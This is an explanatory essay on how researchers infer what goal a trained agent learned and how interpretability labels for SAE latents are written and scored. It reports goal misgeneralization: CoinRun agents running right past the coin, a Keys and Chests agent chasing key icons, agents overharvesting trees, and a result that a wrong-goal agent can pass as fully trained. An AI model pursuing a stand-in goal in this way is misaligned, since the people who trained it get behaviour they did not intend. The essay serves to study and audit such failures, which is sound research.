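The agent probability is the same for the wrong goal as for the robust policy, because it measures only whether some goal on the list explains the path. Choosing between goals requires the posterior, but the paths in the top row can't distinguish "go to the usual square" from "go to wherever the goal is". Both predict the same paths as long as the goal stays put, so if their priors are equal, collecting more such paths leaves their posteriors equal.

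The conclusion also depends on which devices and goals the observer allows. A device that sees one cell ahead is easy to beat, but a more sophisticated table of responses might do better. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define, and that the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to language models. They trained a model to be less toxic and paired its replies with those of the original model. They treated each pair as evidence that the trained model's reward ranks the trained model's reply higher. They modeled this reward as a weighted sum of features of the text, and first assumed that no feature matters more than another. A wide posterior means that many rewards still fit, so they added pairs in rounds and checked that the posterior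 narrowed. When they retrained the original model on the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

However, their measure of the posterior's width can shrink even while two rivals fit the data equally well. Suppose every polite reply in the data is also short. The pairs then determine only the combined weight of politeness and brevity, not how to divide it between them. The method stores a separate range for each weight and ignores how one could trade off against the other, so both ranges narrow as pairs accumulate. A narrow posterior is therefore good evidence only against rivals whose predictions differed somewhere in the data.

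### What ten commas are worth

How much the examples count for depends on where they came from. Suppose commas make up 40% of the punctuation in ordinary text. A researcher picks ten of her unit's firings at random, and all ten are on commas. If the unit tracks commas, this had to happen. If it tracks punctuation and fires equally readily on every mark, each firing had a 40% chance of landing on a comma. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one description than under the other, is

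$$\left(\frac{1}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 9{,}500$$

Even if she had thought "punctuation" a hundred times more plausible beforehand, she should now favour "comma" by about 95 to 1.

When examples come at random from the cases that a rule covers, each new example favours the narrower rules among those that fit. Psychologists who study how people generalise call this the size principle. If a rule covers $|h|$ cases, each example has probability $1/|h|$, and $n$ examples together have probability $(1/|h|)^n$.

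Narrow descriptions gain support quickly only against much broader ones. If semicolons are 2% of punctuation, a unit that tracks commas and semicolons would fire on a comma about 95% of the time. Ten commas in a row would then favour "comma" by a ratio of only about 1.6, and it would take nearly 190 to reach a ratio of 9,500. The calculation also treats the firings as independent, but commas from one shopping list are not, so ten of them are weaker evidence than ten from separate documents.

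The ratio would be much lower if the ten firings were the unit's strongest in a million words instead of a random sample. Researchers often label units from their strongest firings. A punctuation unit that responds slightly more strongly to commas than to other marks could easily have an all-comma top ten. If each of that unit's top firings had a 95% chance of being on a comma, the ratio would fall from 9,500 to about 1.7. If they were certain to be on commas, the ratio would be 1, and the evidence would not favour either description.

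The ratio is also 1 if the researcher chose texts with no punctuation except commas, no matter how many she used. The same is usually true when the rival descriptions are of goals. Langosco and colleagues chose the CoinRun training levels, which would have looked the same whichever goal the agent was learning, so having 100,000 of them gives the narrower goal no advantage.

People don't reliably make this adjustment by instinct, so it is safer to calculate it. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the category, but even then not consistently.

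### Simplicity

Most people would bet on a simple rule before seeing any examples. We can make this precise by giving each rule a prior proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its shortest description in bits, so that a rule one bit shorter starts out twice as probable. Ten randomly drawn examples that were all commas would outweigh a prior advantage of about 13 bits for "punctuation".

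Simplicity often favours the broad description, because dropping a condition tends to make a rule shorter. For example, "a path connects the two points" is shorter than "the two points are opposite each other on the same ring". Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn stand-in goals that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that are achieved more often, such as collecting keys when the intended goal is opening chests.

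Yang and colleagues show that the shortest rule can be the narrowest. Suppose a model has to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and its training strings have at most four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A lookup table that lists those two can be shorter than a rule that compares the counts, so a model trained to find the shortest rule may learn the table. It would then classify every training string correctly but reject 000111. With longer training strings, the table needs more entries while the general rule stays the same length, so the general rule eventually becomes shorter. A researcher who thinks a model learned the broad rule because it is simpler should therefore check how many cases a list would have needed to cover.

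Yang and colleagues also found that what a model can see affects which shortcuts it learns. They trained small networks to work through nested calculations step by step. Some networks saw all the working so far, and others saw only the part they were solving. Both kinds were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than the longest in training. When the working was one and a half to two times that length, accuracy fell to 14% for the networks that saw everything and stayed above 99% for the others. The researcher can therefore cross off her list any rule that depends on something the model could not see.

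### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A counting argument shows that we can't choose between rival descriptions using data alone and also need a prior. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Given that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, they ask what it returns for 0.

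The natural guess is 0, because the function seems to return whatever it receives. But $19^{16}$ functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. One of them is

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

where "mod 19" means taking the remainder after dividing by 19. It matches all three observations and returns 9 for 0. Someone who treats all the functions as equally likely learns nothing about 0 from the observations.

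Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because guessing the next function from past ones is a problem of the same kind, and the same count applies. Simplicity isn't a neutral choice either, because a rule's length depends on the language we describe it in. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can read any prior as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose favouring rules that a short program could produce given everything we already know.

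Before we test a trained network, we already know something about how similar networks turned out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Some agents had one target throughout, and others switched to a second target halfway. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing each pair in mazes and recording which object the agent reached first. The training did not determine these choices, but they were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

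Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour. They kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second target's new features. So an agent that trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses should care less about crosses than one whose first target had nothing in common with red crosses. To set a prior over such an agent's goals, a researcher needs to know its whole training history, including the order.

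She also needs to be careful about borrowing a prior from another study. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred colour to shape, choosing the yellow gem over the red diagonal line 89% of the time. Brown and Young's agents preferred shape, even though both teams used mazes, the same training algorithm and the same broad type of network. Someone who had relied on Brown and Young's result would have predicted the wrong goal for Langosco's agent. If she can, she should train a few agents of her own in the environment she is studying and see which features they tend to learn.

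## Testing a goal by changing the environment

A researcher can use a prior over goals to judge which goal her agent is likely to have. To find out which one it does have, she can put the agent in an environment where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour and see what it does.

A researcher first builds an environment where the rival descriptions of the goal predict different behavior, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle instead of at the end. She checks that the agent can still play the level, because she learns nothing about its goal if it falls into the first pit. She also works out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would pick it up anyway, since the coin may lie on its path. Then she repeats everything, including the training, with several random seeds, because two agents that differ only in their seeds can end up with different goals. A seed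 is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The goal of Langosco and colleagues' agent could have been to go to the coin, to go to the wall beside it or simply to move right.

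Putting the coin in a random place distinguishes the first of these from the other two. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It was still good at the game, so it didn't miss the coin for lack of ability.

Moving the coin can't distinguish "go to the wall" from "move right", because a solid wall stops an agent that is moving right. The team therefore made the wall permeable. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stayed there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

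The wall did affect another part of the agent. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent went through. The actor's behavior therefore fits "move right", but the critic's estimates fit "go to the wall", so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

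An agent that runs past a coin may not care about it, or may not register that it is there. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found some evidence for the second possibility. They trained a helper program to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. When the helper could see the screen, it called the expert 11.4% of the time if the coin was present and never if it was absent. When it could see only the agent's internal activity, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because ledges may have been a good enough cue that the helper never learned to look for the coin.

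### How much 114 out of 114 shows

Suppose the agent has some probability $p$ of not passing through the wall when it gets there. The chance of seeing 114 passes in a row is then $(1-p)^{114}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/114} \approx 0.026$$

So the result rules out, with 95% confidence, an exception rate above about 2.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm, and warns that seeing no harm doesn't show that the drug never causes it. Langosco and colleagues would have needed about 300 passes without an exception to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

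The limit applies only to levels like the ones in the test, and only to runs in which the agent reached the wall. It doesn't cover levels with a different layout or another agent trained the same way with a new seed.

An agent's movement to the right could be described as "tries to get as far right as possible" or "presses the right-hand key". Both descriptions predict that the agent will go through an opening on its right. A level in which the only way right begins with a long detour to the left would distinguish them. If the agent took the detour, that would support the first description, which attributes a goal. If it stayed pressed against the obstacle, the second would be enough to explain its movement.

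### What a blind agent would score

An agent that runs right will pick up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a simple script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score alone is not strong evidence of an interest in coins.

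The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too big to be luck over so many levels, but it isn't good evidence that the agent wanted the coin. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably got further than the script and ran into more coins on the way. Armstrong and colleagues also looked at the agent's behavior and found that in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

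A better baseline is the same agent with an invisible coin, because the agent's abilities stay the same. Shah and colleagues ran this comparison when they repeated the CoinRun experiment with 10 seeds and 1,000 episodes per trained agent. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, but their agent missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible. "Ignores the coin" may therefore be slightly too strong a description of their agent.

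It also helps to know what an agent that does want the coin would score. Armstrong and colleagues developed a method that used unlabelled images from the new levels to propose two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the coin reward. After more training on that reward, the agent got the coin in only 71.70% of levels, so the useful range of scores runs from about 55% to somewhere above 70%, not from 0 to 100%.

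### When training already contained a few separating cases

Training data sometimes include a few inputs that distinguish between the rival goals. In CoinRun, such inputs largely taught the agent the right one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make agents go for coins much further to the left as well.

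More recent experiments give less reason for confidence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested smaller proportions of altered levels in three similar games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Ordinary training still produced mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

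The paper also proves a result that helps to explain why rare cases can fail to correct the agent. Suppose each level is worth between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separate the true goal from its stand-in. An agent that pursues the stand-in perfectly gets full marks on all the other levels, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops a little short of the best possible score. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and

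$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then an agent with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal the network finds easier to learn.

Choosing training levels according to the agent's regret gave better results. Regret is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible score on a level. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often in training. In the corner game, this prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even when only 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the intended one.

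A tester could use the same search to find separating levels she hadn't thought of. But she would need a correct reward for each level, and she would have to check every level the search found, since an agent can also have high regret because a level is hard. The best possible score is also difficult to estimate. In Keys and Chests, one version of the method estimated it from the agent's past attempts and did worse than ordinary training.

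Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game used the top right corner of the screen to show the keys the agent was carrying. Their original agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures, leaving chests unopened. No reward calculation would have suggested looking for this behaviour. "Collects keys" is too narrow to describe it, since the pictures weren't keys the agent could pick up. "Goes to things that look like keys" covers both the pictures and the real keys.

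### The gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues concluded that their maze agent preferred colour to shape because it chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials. That total excludes trials in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem. With 102 trials, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 82% to 94%.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) first checks what the agent could see. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before passing it to the agent. This shrinking made the line disappear in about half the sampled mazes, and the gem in only about a fifth. If the line was missing from half of the original trials, and the agent always went to the gem in those, it chose the gem only about 78% of the time when it could see the line.

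Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze with no dead ends, in which both objects were always visible and had exactly matching colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. They measured ability by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged about 4 for trained agents and 96 for agents moving at random. They also paired the yellow line with an invisible object, and agents heading for the line stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches one object first in 80% of trials may therefore not be seeking the other at all.

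Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. As in the original result, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several equally capable agents showed no preference. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the green line and others for the yellow gem, although all had received the same kind of training.

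The likely explanation is how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that learned to use the green grid will still find a green line, while one that learned to use the red grid will find the gem but may miss the green line. Training doesn't favour either grid strongly enough for every agent to learn to use the same one. The red line didn't divide the agents this way, perhaps because the patterned backgrounds were not equally bright in all three grids. With plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

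To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek took 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. This is good support for the explanation, but it leaves 44% of the variation unaccounted for. They also trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red grid could show the line. They expected these agents to generalise correctly, but the agents split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers had no explanation for this.

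"Prefers colour" therefore failed as a general description of what this training produces. "Goes to whatever shows up in one particular colour grid" fits better, and which grid it is depends on the seed. A person looking at the screen would be unlikely to think of this alternative, because people don't see red and green separately in a yellow line.

Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If about one agent in 500 has an unusual goal like this, a researcher who trains 10 agents has a 2% chance of producing at least one, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

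### Goals between the narrow and the broad one

A test can also show that neither of two competing descriptions is quite right. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, one description was that the agent always wants shields, and the other was that it wants them only when monsters are near. Each game starts with five monsters, and each shield destroys one. The short training games lasted only 25 steps, so Shah and colleagues let the agents play for 200 steps. Agents often destroyed all the monsters before the game ended, which made any further shields useless.

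Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept picking up shields and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but they pursued shields less than an agent that always preferred them would have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, as you would expect if they were indifferent to shields.

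Shah and colleagues trained 10 agents for each episode length and left out the best and worst before averaging. This gives a more stable estimate of how the typical agent behaves, but it could easily remove the kind of outlier that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

Another of their games, Tree Gridworld, makes the condition a matter of number. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. "Chop trees as fast as possible" and "chop trees sustainably" call for much the same behaviour while the agent is still bad at chopping. To see which it was doing later, Shah and colleagues placed it among different numbers of trees and calculated

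$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random agent's score}}{\text{greedy agent's score} - \text{random agent's score}}$$

An affinity of 0 means the agent chops no more than it would by wandering about, and 1 means it chops as fast as it can. When the agent first became competent, it chopped even when only a few trees were left and wiped out nearly all of them. Much later, its affinity was near 0 with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven. A researcher who tested it only among ten trees could not have told these two stages apart.

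An object's position can matter in the same way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* kept the walls and starting point of one maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained on more separating levels succeeded at a larger share of the positions. A researcher who tried only one position might conclude either that such an agent "goes to the cheese" or that it doesn't.

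The method also works on language models. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluated an arithmetic expression with two unknown variables. In each, the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Shah and colleagues also included an instruction for the computer to give the answer once it knew all the values.

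The intended description was "ask for each unknown value", but the examples also fit "ask two questions, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher asked the right number of questions for expressions with one and three unknowns, which ruled out the second description but not the third. Shah and colleagues then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns. Gopher asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied that it was 6, correctly answered 8. Since its arithmetic was right, the needless question came from what it had picked up about the task. If the tests had covered only one and three unknowns, the intended description would have seemed correct.

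### Giving every object a score

If agents can be partly interested in several things, measuring each interest might be better than choosing between two goals. Brown and Young's object scores are one way to do this. They trained 298 agents, 108 without distracting objects and 190 with them. Their test objects came in four colours and six shapes, which made 24 objects, and they tested all 276 pairs. One colour and two of the shapes had never been part of a training goal. Each agent met each pair in 100 mazes, for about 8 million episodes in all.

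An agent could also run out of time after 200 steps without reaching either object. Leaving those episodes aside, the probability that it chose $A$ over $B$ depends on the two objects' scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This model is restrictive because the scores have to be consistent across all the pairs. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring at odds of 3 to 1, and a blue ring over a black diamond at 2 to 1, the model fits only if the agent chooses the red cross over the black diamond at 6 to 1.

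The agents came close to this. Brown and Young fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the more frequent choice in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure excludes pairs for which the agent's choices were within 10 percentage points of even, so it measures how well the scores predict clear preferences.

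The agents generally preferred shape to colour, but not all of them did. One trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. Crosses were the easiest feature for the agents to learn to value, and black was the hardest. The maze walls were also black, which would have made that colour a poor guide to where the object was. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued both blue things and diamonds.

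### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also wanted to predict these preferences without testing the agent at all. Their method, latent policy gradients, treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed target $T$, and its features share the increase according to how easily the network learns each one. Ignoring effects on other features, and assuming that each stage of training runs to the end, feature $i$ of the target object gains

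$$\Delta v_i = \frac{k_i}{k_{\text{colour}} + k_{\text{shape}}}\,(T - v_{\text{object}})$$

where $k_i$ is how easily the network learns that feature and $v_{\text{object}}$ is what the object was already worth to the agent.

Suppose that the target is 1, that every feature is equally easy to learn and that all values start at 0. The formula then gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
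|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the agent already values red when it starts on red crosses, so a red cross is worth 0.5 to it from the start. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and crosses, so crosses end up with half the value they have in the bottom row. Diamonds keep their value in both rows because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

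Some features are easier to learn than others. Brown and Young's fitted figures are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. An agent trained on red crosses should therefore put about two-thirds of the value on the shape, while one trained on red diamonds should put slightly more than half on the colour. This matches the two agents Brown and Young describe.

The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share, although each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young scored its predictions by their error, so 0 is perfect. Predicting that every outcome was equally likely scored 0.368, and the method scored 0.151. No method that gives each object a single score could have done better than 0.092. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so the earlier stage mattered. But a version that used both goals and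 ignored their order scored 0.153, so order made little difference overall. The method also worked reasonably well on kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, its error on agents with two was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely.

They trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having so many similar combinations of colour and shape serves some of the same purpose as using more seeds. That is reasonable for averages, such as the overall advantage of shape, but less so for any single agent. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, it would be risky to assume that a second agent trained on red diamonds would also prefer red.

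### Whether a score can replace the choice

For many pairs of rival descriptions, it is better to estimate the relative weight of each than to choose one. "Wants red things" and "wants crosses" are both poor descriptions of an agent that values each to some extent. Neither description alone reliably predicts whether the agent will choose a red ring or a blue cross, but the relative weights it gives to color and shape do.

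A score made by adding up features can't express every narrow goal. If an agent wants only red crosses, a red cross is worth much more to it than a red ring, but a black cross is worth no more than a black ring. A sum can't produce this pattern, because being a cross adds the same amount whatever the colour. Brown and Young's results suggest that this matters a little for their agents. The lowest possible error was 0.125 when an object's value had to be the sum of its features and 0.092 when each object could have its own value. Adding terms for combinations of features made the predictions slightly worse, but that version also left out the effects of one feature on another.

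In Monster Gridworld, the score for shields should depend on whether there are monsters, so a single score would average over two situations that call for different behaviour. A researcher could score shields separately with and without monsters, but only after thinking to vary whether monsters are present.

A researcher also has to choose which features to score, and these can be too narrow or too broad. Brown and Young treated each shape as a separate feature, but their method also estimates how training on one shape changes the value of another. Training on diamonds raised the value of circles and had almost no effect on the value of hollow diamonds. Training on rings raised the value of hollow diamonds and lowered the value of solid diamonds. This hints that the agents were partly responding to whether a shape was solid or hollow, which wasn't one of the scored features. To check, she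 could train new agents on solid and hollow versions of the same shapes, and see whether a score for "solid" predicts their choices better than separate scores for each shape.

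## Labelling an internal unit neither too broadly nor too narrowly

Labelling a unit inside a language model involves the same choice of level as deciding whether to score an agent's interest in "solid shapes" or in "circles", but with far more units to label. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model read some passages on which a latent fires and write a short label. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents of the small model GPT-2 this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Nobody can check that many labels by hand, so the scoring has to be automatic too. The usual ways of writing and scoring labels can make them too broad or too narrow.

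### Three labels for one latent

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, so someone with only the label and a passage should be able to predict whether the latent fires there. Its example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

Suppose a text of a million words contains "stop" 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't", 40 after "won't" and 900 elsewhere. Real latents are imperfect, so suppose this one fires on 57 of the 60, 38 of the 40, 5 of the other 900, and no other word, for a total of 100 firings.

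| Label | Cases it covers | Firings among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 95 | 95% | 95% |

The label "stop" has low precision because the latent stays silent on 900 of the 1,000 cases it covers, and "stop after don't" has lower recall because it misses 43 of the 100 firings. The F1 score combines the two:

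$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It comes to 0.18 for "stop", 0.71 for "stop after don't" and 0.95 for the third label.

The five stray firings might suggest another label. If all five were on "can't stop", the label "stop after a negative contraction" would raise recall to 100%. But if the text contained "can't stop" 50 times and the latent did not fire on the other 45, precision would fall to 67% and F1 to 0.80, so the third label would still be better.

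*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses "specificity" for how reliably a concept is present when the latent fires, which this report calls recall, and "sensitivity" for how reliably the latent fires on text that fits the label, which this report calls precision.

### Scores that prefer the wrong label

Using some common scores would lead to picking the wrong label from the table. Accuracy, the share of words on which a label predicts correctly, is 99.91% for "stop", because nearly all the words in the text are irrelevant. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firings and the share of non-firings that a label predicts correctly. It is 99.95% for "stop" and only 97.5% for the third label, so it ranks "stop", the worst label in the table, first.

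Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores. They took units whose correct label they knew, then either deleted half of the label's cases at random or added as many wrong cases as it had right ones. A useful score should fall after either change. Recall never fell when they added wrong cases, and precision fell for fewer than half of the units when they deleted right ones. Only five scores passed, including F1 and correlation, while accuracy and balanced accuracy failed. The failures occur mostly with rare properties. In simulated units that fired on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall fell when wrong cases were added, but an SAE's latents usually fire far less often.

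Correlation is the basis of simulation scoring, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads the label and guesses how active the unit is at each word, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. EleutherAI objects that this favours broad labels, since a model that marked every "stop" could still score well. On the whole text it couldn't. When both the firings and the label's cases are rare, the correlation between them is roughly

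$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

which is 0.32 for "stop" and 0.95 for the third label. The bias comes from the choice of passages. To save money, researchers usually score half on the passages where the unit fires most strongly and half on random ones, and the random ones hardly ever contain "stop". When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled evenly, correlation fell for nearly every unit after they added wrong cases. With the usual half-and-half sample it fell for only about 60%.

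Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out how easily a broad label escapes. If a share $q$ of random passages contains a case that the label wrongly covers, the chance that $k$ random passages include at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If one passage in 100 contains "stop" in the wrong context, five random passages have about a 5% chance of showing that the label is too broad, and twenty have about an 18% chance.

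The remedy is to use near misses as negative examples, meaning passages that differ from the positive examples in one respect. For the "stop" latent, these would be passages such as "please stop" and "don't start". EleutherAI suggested finding them automatically by taking passages that activate latents with similar directions. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* describes automatic labels as tending to be too broad, and looks for negative sentences that closely resemble the positive ones.

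Precision will be much lower on a test set full of near misses than on ordinary text, so the figure depends on how many near misses the set contains. It is better to report results for random and near-miss negatives separately, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. Its near misses are passages on which a similar latent fires and the latent under test does not.

### The strongest firings

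The passages used to write a label matter as much as those used to score it. A label written only from a latent's strongest firings can be too narrow or too broad. If the "stop" latent's ten strongest firings are all on "don't stop", a label written from them could leave out "won't". EleutherAI found that labels written from the strongest firings were too narrow and did worse than labels written from a sample of all firings. The same ten passages could also lead to the overly broad label "stop", since none of them shows the latent not firing on that word.

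Researchers have often tested a label by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most and asking whether the label fits. This can reveal a label that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the test measures only recall, meaning how many of those inputs the label covers. The label "stop" would therefore get full marks even if the unit fired on only some uses of the word.

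Sampling from a unit's whole range of activity helps both when writing a label and when scoring it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the labelling model up to ten of a latent's strongest firings and five from each quarter of its range. It then uses a different language model to test the label on separate articles.

Another test has the opposite bias. A language model writes new passages that fit the label, and the score is the share that activate the latent. For the label "stop after don't", nearly every passage would activate it, but the score would not reflect that the latent also fires after "won't". The test measures precision, so recall needs a separate check.

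Even a label that does well on all these tests may reveal little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four standard measures. A good label shows that someone can describe when a latent fires, but not that the SAE has learned a property the model uses.

### Testing labels in both directions

Huang and colleagues were among the first to measure both errors on a large set of automatic labels. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons, the raw units of a network, in the language model GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had another model list 20 words or phrases covered by a given label and write a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, they searched a large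 body of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them.

The 300 labels were among the best-scoring 0.6%, but their average precision was only 0.64 and their average recall 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. That label is both too broad and too narrow, so making it more general or more specific won't fix it. Among these 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, partly because the scores lay in a narrow range, so people couldn't rely on the score to pick out the best labels.

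Huang and colleagues tested only labels for raw neurons. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed a set of tests for both neurons and SAE latents. The set includes a causal test, which steers the model with the unit and checks whether the concept appears in its output, and three tests of when the unit fires:

- Clarity compares the unit's activity on passages that a language model wrote from the label with its activity on random passages.
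- Responsiveness takes natural passages with various levels of activity and asks whether the unit is more active on those that fit the label.
- Purity uses the same natural passages and asks whether the unit's strong firings are all on ones that fit.

Puri and colleagues treat the unit as a classifier of the concept, while EleutherAI treats the label as a classifier of the unit, so their "precision" and "recall" are the reverse of those used here. Low purity mostly means the label misses many of the unit's strong firings, which is low recall in the table above.

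One latent responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", as in having experience under your belt, but it was labelled just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because new sentences about belts didn't activate the latent. The natural passages probably contained few ordinary belts, so they had the same weakness as random negatives.

*FADE* also gives a reason to doubt that simulation scoring always favours broad labels. When Puri and colleagues selected the tenth of neuron labels with the best simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness improved only slightly and purity got worse. If the highest-scoring labels were mainly broad, purity should have risen, because a broad label covers more of the cases in which a unit fires. But a neuron can respond to several things, and a label for one of them could score well on a small sample while missing the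 rest. The bias towards broad labels is therefore more likely to matter for latents that respond to one thing.

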